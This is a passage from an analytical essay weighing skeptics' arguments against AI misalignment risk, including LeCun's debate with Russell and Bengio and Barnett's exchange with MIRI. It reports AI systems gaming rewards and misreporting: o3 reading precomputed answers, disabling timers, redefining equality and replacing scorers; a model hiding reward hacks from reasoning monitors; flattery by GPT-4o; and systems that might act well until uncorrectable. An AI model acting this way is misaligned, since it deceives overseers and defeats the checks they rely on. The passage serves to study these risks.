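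Lanier tries to show that a machine's goals hardly matter. He imagines a small assassination drone that anyone can make on a 3D printer, launched either by teenagers or terrorists or by an AI. People die either way, so he thinks society should concentrate on the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. This is sensible for drones, since keeping them out of circulation would protect people from both human and AI attackers. But it only works for actuators that somebody has thought of. Anyone determined to kill people would look for other methods, and how many they found would depend on their capability, which Lanier leaves out.

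*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls a more general version of this view the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, ignorance and malice. People already have good reasons to reduce those failings, the argument goes, so they have little need to devote many resources to scenarios about superintelligence.

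Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing human failings would prevent many serious harms, but they don't think it makes work on misalignment unnecessary. If "frailty" covers every decision that turns out badly, then all AI disasters involve frailty, but knowing that doesn't help anyone prevent them. Finding out which mistakes matter most may require studying the extreme scenarios. One of the failings they list is telling a system to do the wrong thing and having it comply, which Russell would call the alignment problem.

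Others object that talking about superintelligence makes present problems worse. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this Distraction Argument in two steps. First, talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
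- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

Second, if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation, invading privacy and making biased decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues judge these claims "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while discussion of existential risk increased.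 They concede that there may be some trade-offs, since cleaning biased or toxic material out of training data, for example, may do nothing about existential risk.

One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so they are not all neutral. Their criticism of the four effects is persuasive, but their evidence about attention is weaker. Even if interest in AI ethics grew by 20%, it might have grown by 40% without the competition, and we can't tell from a few bills whether it would have.

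The Distraction Argument would not refute the misalignment argument even if it were correct, because a true warning can also draw attention away from other problems. In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, Mitchell complained that existential threats take the focus away from more important things. But she also said such threats were very unlikely, because she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Only this second claim, which is not about distraction, counts against the misalignment argument.

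### Failing at the task or succeeding at the wrong one

*The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) describes a fairly broad consensus that language models could do harm either because they aren't sophisticated enough or because they are sophisticated but hard to control. One can distinguish these in a particular case by asking whether the system failed at the intended task or succeeded at a different one.

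In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) gives a simple example of the first kind of failure, a crude chess program that loses to mediocre opponents. Its goal is to win, as its designer intended, but it isn't good enough. He contrasts it with a program that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a spot where it could circle endlessly, crashing into a wall and another boat, and score more than is possible by racing properly. Racing normally would have been easier, so its failure to finish the race wasn't due to a lack of skill.

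A misclassified photograph is harder to judge, because either kind of failure could produce a single wrong label. A tester would have to look at the pattern of errors to tell which had occurred. Suppose the tester compares the network described in The Christian Science Monitor, which detected blurred backgrounds instead of animals, with a network that has learned almost nothing. Each network is shown 100 photographs of every type in the table below. The invented figures show how many each network labels as containing an animal.

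| Photographs | Blur detector | Weak network |
|---|---|---|
| Animal, blurred background | 95 | 52 |
| Animal, sharp background | 8 | 50 |
| No animal, blurred background | 93 | 50 |
| No animal, sharp background | 6 | 48 |

Both networks are right 51% of the time. The weak network is close to guessing, but the blur detector is very good at a task it was not meant to learn. Getting better at detecting blur would not help it find animals. Dung suggests that a systematic error of this kind might count as misalignment in an informal sense. The word "goal" still does not quite fit a network that only attaches labels.

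Under the same test, some of the skeptics' own examples may turn out to be systems that succeed at the wrong task. Marcus and Davis mention an Amazon recruitment program that was persistently biased against women. If a program like that has learned to choose people who resemble past hires, it may be doing so very accurately, even though people would call it stupid.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2022) gives a clearer case. The researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program received 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places,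 the program still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In this case the designers had specified the reward correctly, since they wanted the program to get the coin and rewarded it only for that. But going right had always led to the coin, and going right was apparently easier to learn. To check this, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The component that estimated how good each position was gave its highest scores to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different wrong goal from the part that chose the moves.

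Langosco and colleagues also gave the test a mathematical form. For any path τ that a system takes, they compare two probabilities:

- p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if the system is pursuing some goal, averaged over the goals it might have.
- p_dev(τ) is the probability of that path if the system is following some fixed pattern of behavior without pursuing a goal.

A system shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new setting but its behavior τ is, on average, more probable for a system pursuing a goal, p_agt(τ), than for one that isn't, p_dev(τ). The researchers who proposed this test tried it on a small grid. When a system walked reliably to the place where its target used to be, the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. When another system got stuck after they moved its starting point, the probability was only 7%. They acknowledge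 that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

A skeptic could still fairly call the CoinRun program stupid, since it may not have recognized the coin in an unfamiliar place. But greater skill wouldn't necessarily have fixed the problem, because a program that was better at jumping would have reached the wrong place sooner.

Different training did fix the failure. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved goal generalization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that a program trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reported success even when the coins were always on the right in training, using a program that kept learning in the new levels without any further reward. These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew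 which mistake to look for.

### How much harm a wrong goal can do

The failures in CoastRunners and CoinRun show that misalignment doesn't require much intelligence, but they were harmless. The damage from a wrong goal depends on what the system can do and what people let it control. A program that always moves to the right loses a few points in a video game, but one that drove a truck that way could kill people.

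Incompetence can be as deadly as a wrong goal at a given moment. But Langosco and colleagues think wrong goals may be more dangerous overall, because a competent system can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one causes accidents. This comparison probably underrates accidents, which can be enormous when people depend on a system. Still, greater competence tends to reduce accidents, and it could make a wrong goal more harmful.

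Dung uses CoastRunners and ChatGPT to argue that misalignment will become more dangerous in later systems. He counts some of ChatGPT's false statements in early 2023, such as its insistence that 47 is larger than 64, as misalignment. One of his reasons is that language models do better at reasoning and mathematics when asked to think step by step. He takes this to show that they already had the knowledge they needed. The ChatGPT example is less convincing than CoastRunners, because writing out the steps may give a model an ability it otherwise lacks, as paper does for a pupil who can't do long division in his head. Dung admits that capability and alignment can't always be separated cleanly.

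He concludes from these cases that misalignment is hard to predict and fix, sometimes hard to detect, and possible under several training methods. He also thinks machine learning produces some degree of misalignment by default. Two cases chosen because they went wrong can't show how often systems go wrong, though he is right that designers usually need several attempts to find a reward that works.

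Dung sees some reasons for hope about more capable systems. They might learn more reliably from human feedback, and companies have less reason to deploy a misaligned system because it is less useful. But he expects the problem to get harder overall. A more capable system is better at finding exploits like the one in the boat race. A weaker program might have missed that exploit and raced properly. People would also find it harder to check the work of a system better at science than they are, and a system that understood its own situation might behave well until people could no longer correct it.

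The point about exploits follows from his examples. The last point depends on instrumental convergence, and the examples are not evidence of that, because the boat never tried to stop anyone from changing its reward.

Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* describes an informal 2021 survey in which some AI safety researchers put the chance of serious risks from misalignment below 5% and others put it above 95%. It also quotes LeCun, who said in 2023 that customers and regulators would put huge pressure on companies to get rid of unaligned systems. That pressure should work well when the failure is obvious, as with a boat that drives in circles, but it would not have worked against the CoinRun program while every coin was on the right, because customers would have seen a program that was very good at collecting coins.

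## What skeptics said when they addressed misalignment directly

LeCun's faith in customers and regulators was a small part of his case. He had made a fuller case in 2019, in the online argument with Russell, Zador and Bengio, and most of it would still apply if AI became very capable. He thought engineers could give a machine decent objectives and fix any that turned out badly. Most other skeptics who addressed misalignment itself relied on some version of these two ideas.

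### LeCun's safeguards

LeCun said he understood Russell's calculation about the coffee robot. He thought it was relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines but still gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared leaving out the safeguards to building a car without brakes.

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun proposed that designers put safeguard terms in a robot's objective from the start, so that it would lose more by hurting somebody than it could gain by delivering coffee. They should also be able to add new terms if the robot misbehaved in a way nobody had foreseen. If all that failed, he said, a second machine built only to neutralize rogue machines would stop the first one.

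The safeguard terms are an answer to the misalignment argument's second premise, that a capable system's objective may differ from what people want. The new terms and the defensive machine are answers to the fourth premise, that people might be unable to correct or stop the system in time. None of these proposals requires the dangerous machine to be weak. LeCun expected machines to be easier to correct than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while society can shape people only indirectly, through education and laws.

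Russell replied that people put wrong objectives into machines "all the time". The usual method in AI assumes that designers know the right objective and can write it down, but he saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that there were too many caveats to list and strong pressure to make money from AI before it was safe enough.

LeCun cited his own employer, Facebook, as an example of a company correcting its objectives. He said it had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this supported his own argument. Facebook had changed the objective because it was the wrong one, he said, and had already put it into a system that was "not super-smart" but reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun considered this unremarkable,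 since in his view people always correct incentives when bad side effects appear.

They were both right about Facebook. After that example, LeCun's answer to the second premise, that only a very stupid company would give a powerful system the wrong objective, looks weak. His answer to the fourth looks stronger, because Facebook did change the objective. But the software had no means of preventing the change and, as Russell later pointed out, didn't know that human beings existed. The example is therefore weak evidence about correcting a system that understands what its engineers are about to do.

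LeCun also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anybody had designed climate change. Fossil-fuel companies had pursued profit and, in his view, outwitted everyone else. Pinker later gave a simpler explanation, that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. On either account, the damage could happen without anyone intending it.

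The defensive machine is the least convincing of LeCun's proposals. He said it would win "every time" if it had similar computing resources, because specialized machines always beat general ones. But stopping a rogue general machine is not a specialized task, though his rule may be fair for board games. If the machine could attack through a power grid, through a laboratory or by deceiving an employee, the defender would have to understand all of them. Bengio took Russell to be worried that the defenders would have weapons and could be misaligned too. LeCun answered that they would be like police with jurisdiction only over AI, but somebody would still have to specify that jurisdiction correctly.

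LeCun suggested a similar remedy for machines clever enough to foil attempts to set their objectives. Equally powerful machines would set the objectives instead. He compared this to a pair of neural networks in which one produces, say, fake photographs and the other learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio pointed out that if the second network stops learning, the first ends up producing a single kind of output that fools it. An AI judge would have the same weakness unless it kept improving along with the machine it judged.

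Bengio thought the whole dispute was about whether people can handle misalignment. He considered it reasonable to think they would learn to, though not certain that they would. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell might not be. In a world of 8 billion people, a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths, so people who agree on the probability could still disagree about whether to worry.

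LeCun ended by saying he thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be changeable, and people must change them whenever bad effects emerge. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people could not modify. Bengio replied that when agents were weak, their mistakes had mostly been local and limited. More powerful agents would exploit a badly written objective more easily, do more damage, and leave people less time to react.

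### Many goals and careful tests

Pinker accepted more of his opponents' premises than LeCun did. In a conversation with Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he agreed that intelligence doesn't determine goals and called the orthogonality thesis a "fancy-schmancy" name for Hume's distinction between the two. But he denied that anyone would build the machine in the scare stories. He argued that engineers don't design cars only for speed, but also install brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He thought engineers didn't need to be warned against giving an untested machine one vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure, because doing so was obviously moronic.

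Russell called the difference between one goal and many a red herring. However many goals a machine has, they amount to a ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will be wrong if it omits something people care about. A designer could include a thousand things people value and still forget a million others. Nobody lists the color of the sky as a human value, but many people would be upset if a machine turned the sky orange with pink stripes. An optimizer will typically push whatever the designer left out to an extreme, because that improves its score on what the designer included.

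Imagine a machine that divides 100 units of water among five uses that people value equally, with each extra unit mattering less than the one before. Its designers remember homes, farms, factories and power stations but forget the river's fish. It then solves this problem:

maximize √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃ + √x₄, subject to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ = 100

The four listed uses get 25 units each and the river, x₅, gets none. If the designers had included the fish, every use would have received 20. The machine dries up the river to give each of the other uses only five more units. Adding a term for fish would fix this, but it would not protect a sixth use the designers had also forgotten.

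The example also partly supports Pinker. If fish needed no water, or if the machine had to leave most of the river alone, forgetting the fish would do little harm. An omission is catastrophic only if people can't do without the missing thing and the machine has enough control to sacrifice it.

Pinker's other safeguard was to "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything. Russell answered that engineers can't reliably test even ordinary software and chips. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of arithmetic examples and still missed a fault in the circuitry. A test of a powerful AI would have to cover both the program and all the ways it might use the world. Tests also tend to sample ordinary cases, but an optimizer looks for whatever scores highest, which may be very unusual.

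Pinker's answers to the second and fourth premises don't depend on AI being weak, but he also doubted the first premise, that people might build AI much more capable than themselves. He said that in many discussions one could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" without changing the meaning. He then used Russell's point about testing against him, arguing that if the world is too complicated for engineers to predict everything a machine might do, it is also too complicated for a machine to outsmart everyone flawlessly.

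That is a good objection to stories in which the machine never makes a mistake. It is less effective against the general argument, because the engineers have to rule out every disastrous plan, while the machine has to find only one that works. In Russell's examples, social media and fossil fuels also do great harm, though nobody predicted the world in detail.

Even Russell told Pinker that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He thought people would probably get early warnings, and if they couldn't solve the problem, they would probably restrict further development or find a way to make AI provably safe. But he thought they could do this only if they discussed how such systems might fail, as nuclear engineers do when they ask what happens if molten sodium meets water. Russell and Pinker both expected people to learn from mistakes, but Russell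 was more worried that they might not learn enough in time.

### Goals that nobody can insert

Mitchell returned to the subject in 2022, in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*. She begins with an old computer that had a command called "DWIM", for "Do What I Mean", which guessed what she had meant when she mistyped something. She then gives examples of machines that do what people say instead of what they mean. In one, a programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a network that rewarded speed and penalized hits on the front bumper, so the robot drove backward.

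Mitchell doubts that such cases lead to catastrophe. Bostrom's scenario requires a machine to become superintelligent without any goals of its own and then be given goals by people. She writes that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports this possibility. As in her earlier op-ed, she thinks a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals through a social and cultural upbringing. She adds that nobody can define the alignment problem, let alone solve it, until scientists understand what intelligence is and how far it can be separated from the rest of the mind.

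This is an objection to the second premise as Bostrom presents it, and it doesn't depend on AI remaining weak. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because if nobody can define the problem, nobody can rule it out. People can also make progress without a complete theory, as engineers did when they put safety valves on boilers long before they had a science of heat.

Another part of the essay does rely on the limits of AI in 2022. Mitchell discusses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behavior instead of being given an objective. Researchers had used such methods to teach robots backflips by having people choose the better attempt from pairs of short clips. She thought kindness and truthfulness would be far harder to teach. People want an assistant to tell the truth, but sometimes they want it to protect somebody's privacy or avoid an insult,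 and no one can list all the exceptions. Machines would first have to grasp humanlike concepts, which she considered the most important open problem in AI.

Mitchell's main argument is a problem for LeCun as well as for Bostrom. LeCun's plan requires engineers to add a term to a machine's objective when the machine misbehaves. If Mitchell is right that goals develop and can't easily be inserted, engineers can't easily insert corrections either. Like teachers, they could reward good behavior but couldn't be sure what the machine had learned from the reward.

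### Machines that start out clumsy

Mitchell and LeCun argued in Toronto on June 22, 2023, against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. According to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), audience opinion moved by 3% toward Mitchell and LeCun, which won them the debate, though a shift that small is very weak evidence about the arguments.

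The Hub, a Canadian news site, interviewed all four speakers just before the debate. Mitchell and LeCun agreed that the motion was wrong but gave different reasons. Mitchell said that AI systems had no agency or desires, and she didn't expect them to become autonomous enough in the near future to replace people in every part of life. This was a doubt about the first premise, and it depended on AI's capability being weak. She also argued that society's institutions and technologies form layers that protect it from sudden shocks. This argument concerns the fourth premise and could apply to more capable machines too, though how well the layers protect society depends on the shock.

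LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem". He said that asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe, before anyone had built one. In his view, human-level AI would be developed gradually rather than emerge one day. People would first build versions considerably less intelligent than themselves, run them where they could switch them off, and slowly make them smarter. He said that if people couldn't make the machines safe, they wouldn't build them, just as they had given up on nuclear-powered cars.

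In 2019 LeCun mentioned that early jetliners lost wings. Those accidents killed people, but the rest of the world carried on, and investigators could study the wreckage so that engineers could learn from it. The comparison holds for AI as long as its worst early failures also leave people able to study them.

LeCun also conceded that language models like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe", and would remain so if people managed to scale them up to human-level intelligence. He didn't believe that was possible, and he bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years (by mid-2028). He had a design for such a system, but nobody had built it, so he didn't know whether it would work. So far, developers have extended language models rather than abandoned them, so LeCun was optimistic about a different kind of machine from the one they are building.

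The philosopher Nicholas Agar had already given the fullest argument for learning as we go. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), he accepts that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent machine, but he distinguishes unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they can't. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometers on one charge. Engineers could reasonably expect to improve on that by continuing their existing work, whereas nobody had any idea how to bring a live Tyrannosaurus back from the past. Agar thinks control is like the battery problem, because the same progress that creates the control problem will also solve it.

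Agar expects this because machines will acquire agency, the ability to make plans and carry them out, only gradually. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. Agar calls such a system a clumsy agent, and expects the first autonomous machines to be clumsy too. If one is supposed to study the causes of cancer and decides to give people the disease, it may abruptly start recommending tobacco and sunbeds. People will notice and get what he calls "do overs", or chances to try again. He accepts that a clumsy machine might kill its operator by cutting off the oxygen to her room, but thinks it would fail if it tried to start a nuclear war.

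Agar mainly disputes the fourth premise, but he also thinks that machines with bad goals will become rarer as people correct them. He assumes that the machines start out weak, which is much safer than assuming they will stay weak. He claims that the risk is low enough to accept for the benefits of AI, not that it is zero.

The battery comparison leaves out an important difference in what can be measured. Engineers can tell whether a battery has improved by measuring how far a car travels on one charge, but no comparable measurement exists for whether a machine has good goals.

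### When trial and error works

LeCun's, Pinker's and Agar's arguments all assume that people will find and correct a bad objective before it causes irreversible harm. Russell and Bengio disagree with them mainly about whether this will happen, and the answer doesn't depend on whether AI is impressive today.

The speed of AI progress matters because it limits the number of attempts. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, the length of tasks that AI agents can finish would grow from one hour to a 40-hour work week in about 19 months. That still leaves time for several versions of a model, but much less time than the aviation industry had.

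The quality of the corrections may matter more. Suppose a fault is harmless in early versions of a system and catastrophic in a later one. Testers have an even chance of noticing it in each early version. Once they notice it, they correct it, but some corrections remove only the visible signs, and then nobody notices the fault again. With *d* as the chance of noticing the fault in one version, *n* as the number of early versions and *h* as the share of corrections that merely conceal it:

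chance that the fault survives = (1 − *d*)ⁿ + *h* × [1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ]

| Early versions | Every correction works | One correction in 20 conceals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

Agar is right that a few more attempts make the danger negligible if every correction works. But if one correction in 20 conceals the fault instead of fixing it, the risk never falls below 5%, however many attempts people get. The figures are invented, and somebody might find a concealed fault by another method. Still, the example shows that the number of attempts alone doesn't determine whether the danger becomes negligible.

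Agar assumed that programmers could rewrite "any offending lines of code", and LeCun assumed that they could modify the objective directly. A trained language model has no such lines, and its developers can reward or penalize only what they can observe. This makes concealed misalignment more likely than either of them had reason to expect.

### Two corrections

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. The following month, it said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was partly to blame. The company's tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

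This is close to what LeCun described in the case of Facebook, except that the correction took days instead of years. It also supports Russell's doubts about testing, since the fault got through testing and reached millions of people before it was corrected. OpenAI could fix it quickly because flattery is easy to notice, the harm was mostly limited, and the company still had the previous version.

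Google's experience was less encouraging. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working toward an answer. Google used the run to estimate how such pressure affects the shortcuts a model takes when it hacks its reward.

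During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. Anyone who judged by the reasoning alone would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase applies to the shortcuts themselves, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned in its reasoning fell slightly, from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. Even a careful reader of the reasoning would miss the unmentioned ones.

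Google had reason to blame the training pressure applied to the reasoning, rather than training in general, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training signal. Training against a fixed judge can produce output that satisfies the judge without being any better, which is the weakness Bengio had pointed out in LeCun's paired networks.

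The result is modest because it came from one small run that was not part of any production model, and because taking a shortcut on a training task is very different from resisting a shutdown. Google also found the effect itself by analyzing the run afterward. In that sense, trial and error worked, but it worked because Google could examine the solutions as well as the reasoning. A fault that left no trace in the solutions would have been much harder to find.

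Developers can also overlook a relevant ability because they have no test for it. Cheng reports that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

A company can also repeat an error after finding it once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar problem at another company. (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning.) One technical error exposed some of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning to the training signal near the end of its training. Another exposed about 8% of the reasoning of a later model, Claude Mythos, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anybody noticed. The post argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after discovering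 the first error. It doesn't establish that the exposure made these models conceal anything, and the effect may have been much smaller than in Google's run.

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Mythos Preview. It didn't believe the errors posed significant safety risks for a model that capable, but said the same standard of rigor "would be insufficient for more capable future models". Bengio had made much the same point to LeCun seven years earlier.

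## Whether models that understand people's wishes act on them

Researchers can now test the common-sense argument on language models. In 2019, its supporters were describing a machine that nobody had built. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer ordinary moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant. Models still show poor judgment in places, but they have learned a great deal about what people want, so researchers can check whether the models act on it.

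Both sides expected capable machines to learn what people want, so the fact that models have learned it favors neither. They disagree about what a model will do when it knows what someone wants but could score better by doing something else. If Marcus and Davis are right, a plain instruction should be enough to keep it honest. If Mitchell is right, a generally intelligent machine should need little instruction, because its values will have developed along with its understanding. People who accept the orthogonality thesis should not be surprised if a model understands what someone wants and does something else, but the thesis doesn't predict how often this will happen.

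### Requests taken as intended

In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia* to explain misalignment. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Language models mostly don't behave like the broom. A model asked for a short summary doesn't reply with a single word, though nothing could be shorter. Brooks and Pinker found it hard to believe that a brilliant machine would be so absurdly literal, and they were right about the systems built so far.

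In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal was to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. The AI turned the solar system into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who had wanted the answer. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026 without seizing resources in this way. In an earlier attempt, Anthropic had asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude did not find a proof, which would have given Bostrom's AI a reason to acquire more computers, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

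This is evidence against the view that a machine able to solve such a problem would already be dangerous. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument, which concerns a machine powerful enough to seize resources successfully. Someone who accepts that argument might have given only a 2% chance that a model in 2026 would try to seize resources during such a project, because the attempt would probably fail. That person would have thought peaceful success 98% likely, and skeptics would have thought it nearly certain, so seeing it happen should hardly change anyone's mind.

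The project also gave Claude little opportunity to cheat, because a proof checker rejects almost everything except a correct proof. The accepted proof still fell short of what mathematicians wanted, since it showed that the hypothesis is true but people don't yet know why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", ran to more than 250,000 pages.

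### Barnett's argument and MIRI's reply

Matthew Barnett thought that successes like GPT-4's should make MIRI more optimistic. His *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) distinguishes two problems. The first is to specify human values, by which he means producing a function that can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. The second is to get a machine to care about that function's judgments. He argued that GPT-4 was close to solving the first, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a reasonable verdict.

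Barnett thought GPT-4 was more useful than a machine that merely understands human values. Such a machine might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 states its judgments openly, so engineers could consult it while building something else. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected machines to be unable to understand them, though many readers thought he was making the second claim.

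Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. The hard part, he wrote, was getting the right thing into its preferences, and a model that predicts human moral opinions hasn't necessarily adopted any of them.

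MIRI's earlier writing supports parts of both accounts. In its 2017 technical agenda, MIRI said that it would not be enough for a system to be intelligent enough to work out the intended goals, because its designers must also build it to pursue them. Rob Bensinger had made the same distinction in his essay about the genie that knows but doesn't care. But Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he treated choosing an objective and getting the machine to pursue it as separate problems, and presented both as important.

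MIRI also expected machines to understand language much later than they did. In 2010, Yudkowsky wrote "Well said" in response to a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. The remark was about how quickly superintelligence would arrive, so it doesn't show that he thought language was the main difficulty in alignment. But if he expected only a short gap between machines understanding language and becoming superintelligent, he had little reason to plan on using a machine's understanding while it was still weak. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach GPT-4's command of language so early.

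Barnett therefore seems right that MIRI treated specification as a hard problem and that it turned out easier. MIRI is right that it had always named a second problem. How much the news should change anyone's estimate depends on how they had divided the difficulty:

chance of success = P(people can specify good values) × P(the machine adopts them | people can specify them)

Someone who gave specification a 50% chance of being solved, and pointing a powerful mind at the specified goal a 10% chance, would put the overall chance of success at 5%. Solving specification would double that to 10%. Someone who had already given specification a 95% chance would go only from 9.5% to 10%. Soares was closer to the second position by the time of the dispute, since he said he had long thought that most of the problem was pointing a powerful mind at anything at all.

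Several commenters doubted that a model's moral judgment would help engineers much. One pointed out that a program could also telephone a random person and ask what was good, and nobody thinks this solves alignment. Others answered that such a person would be slow and lack context, whereas a model can follow another system's work in detail and judge every step. That is a real advantage, but its value depends on whether a system trained on those judgments aims to do good or only to satisfy the judge.

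Another reply was that values might be harder to instill than knowledge. If a model has false beliefs about chemistry, its predictions fail and training corrects it. But a model with bad aims can still predict chemistry perfectly, so training doesn't correct those aims in the same way. A critic objected that developers could devote half of the training examples to good behavior, so that training would penalize bad behavior as much as factual errors.

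The defenders of MIRI's view answered that a model with some unrelated goal could behave well throughout training because it believed that good behavior served that goal. It would get the same score as a model that cared about people, so training would not favor either. This is possible, but the argument doesn't show how likely it is. Vojta Kovarik, who shared much of MIRI's view, thought that existing models did care about people's preferences. He doubted whether powerful systems would do so robustly, without also caring about other things, once developers pushed them much harder to get results.

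### Cheating that the model recognized

Developers did train models harder, using reinforcement learning on programming tasks that a computer could score. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR found that some of these models cheated on its tests. Most of the examples come from o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers.

On one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation on a graphics chip. The scoring system had already calculated the correct answer for comparison. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's program searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing system, so it appeared to run almost instantly. On another task, o3 changed the meaning of "equals" so that any answer it gave would count as correct. On a third, it replaced the scoring program with one that always gave full marks.

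Cheating was rare on most of METR's tasks. METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large and varied collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was about 30%, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made it easier to bypass. Both rates could be too low, because each of METR's two methods for finding suspicious runs missed cases that the other caught.

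METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan in the first example adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that it had done what the user wanted, so the question did not automatically elicit a "no".

METR also tested whether instructions would help. It added different sentences to the prompt for one of the research tasks, ran o3 20 times with each, and counted how often its first response described a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, reproduces the results:

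| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to stick to the approach that the designer had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A story about helping researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs for each version, chance could easily explain most of the differences between the rows, but the sample is large enough to rule out a big improvement. If "please do not reward hack" had lowered the true rate to 25%, we would see 14 or more in 20 only about three times in 100,000.

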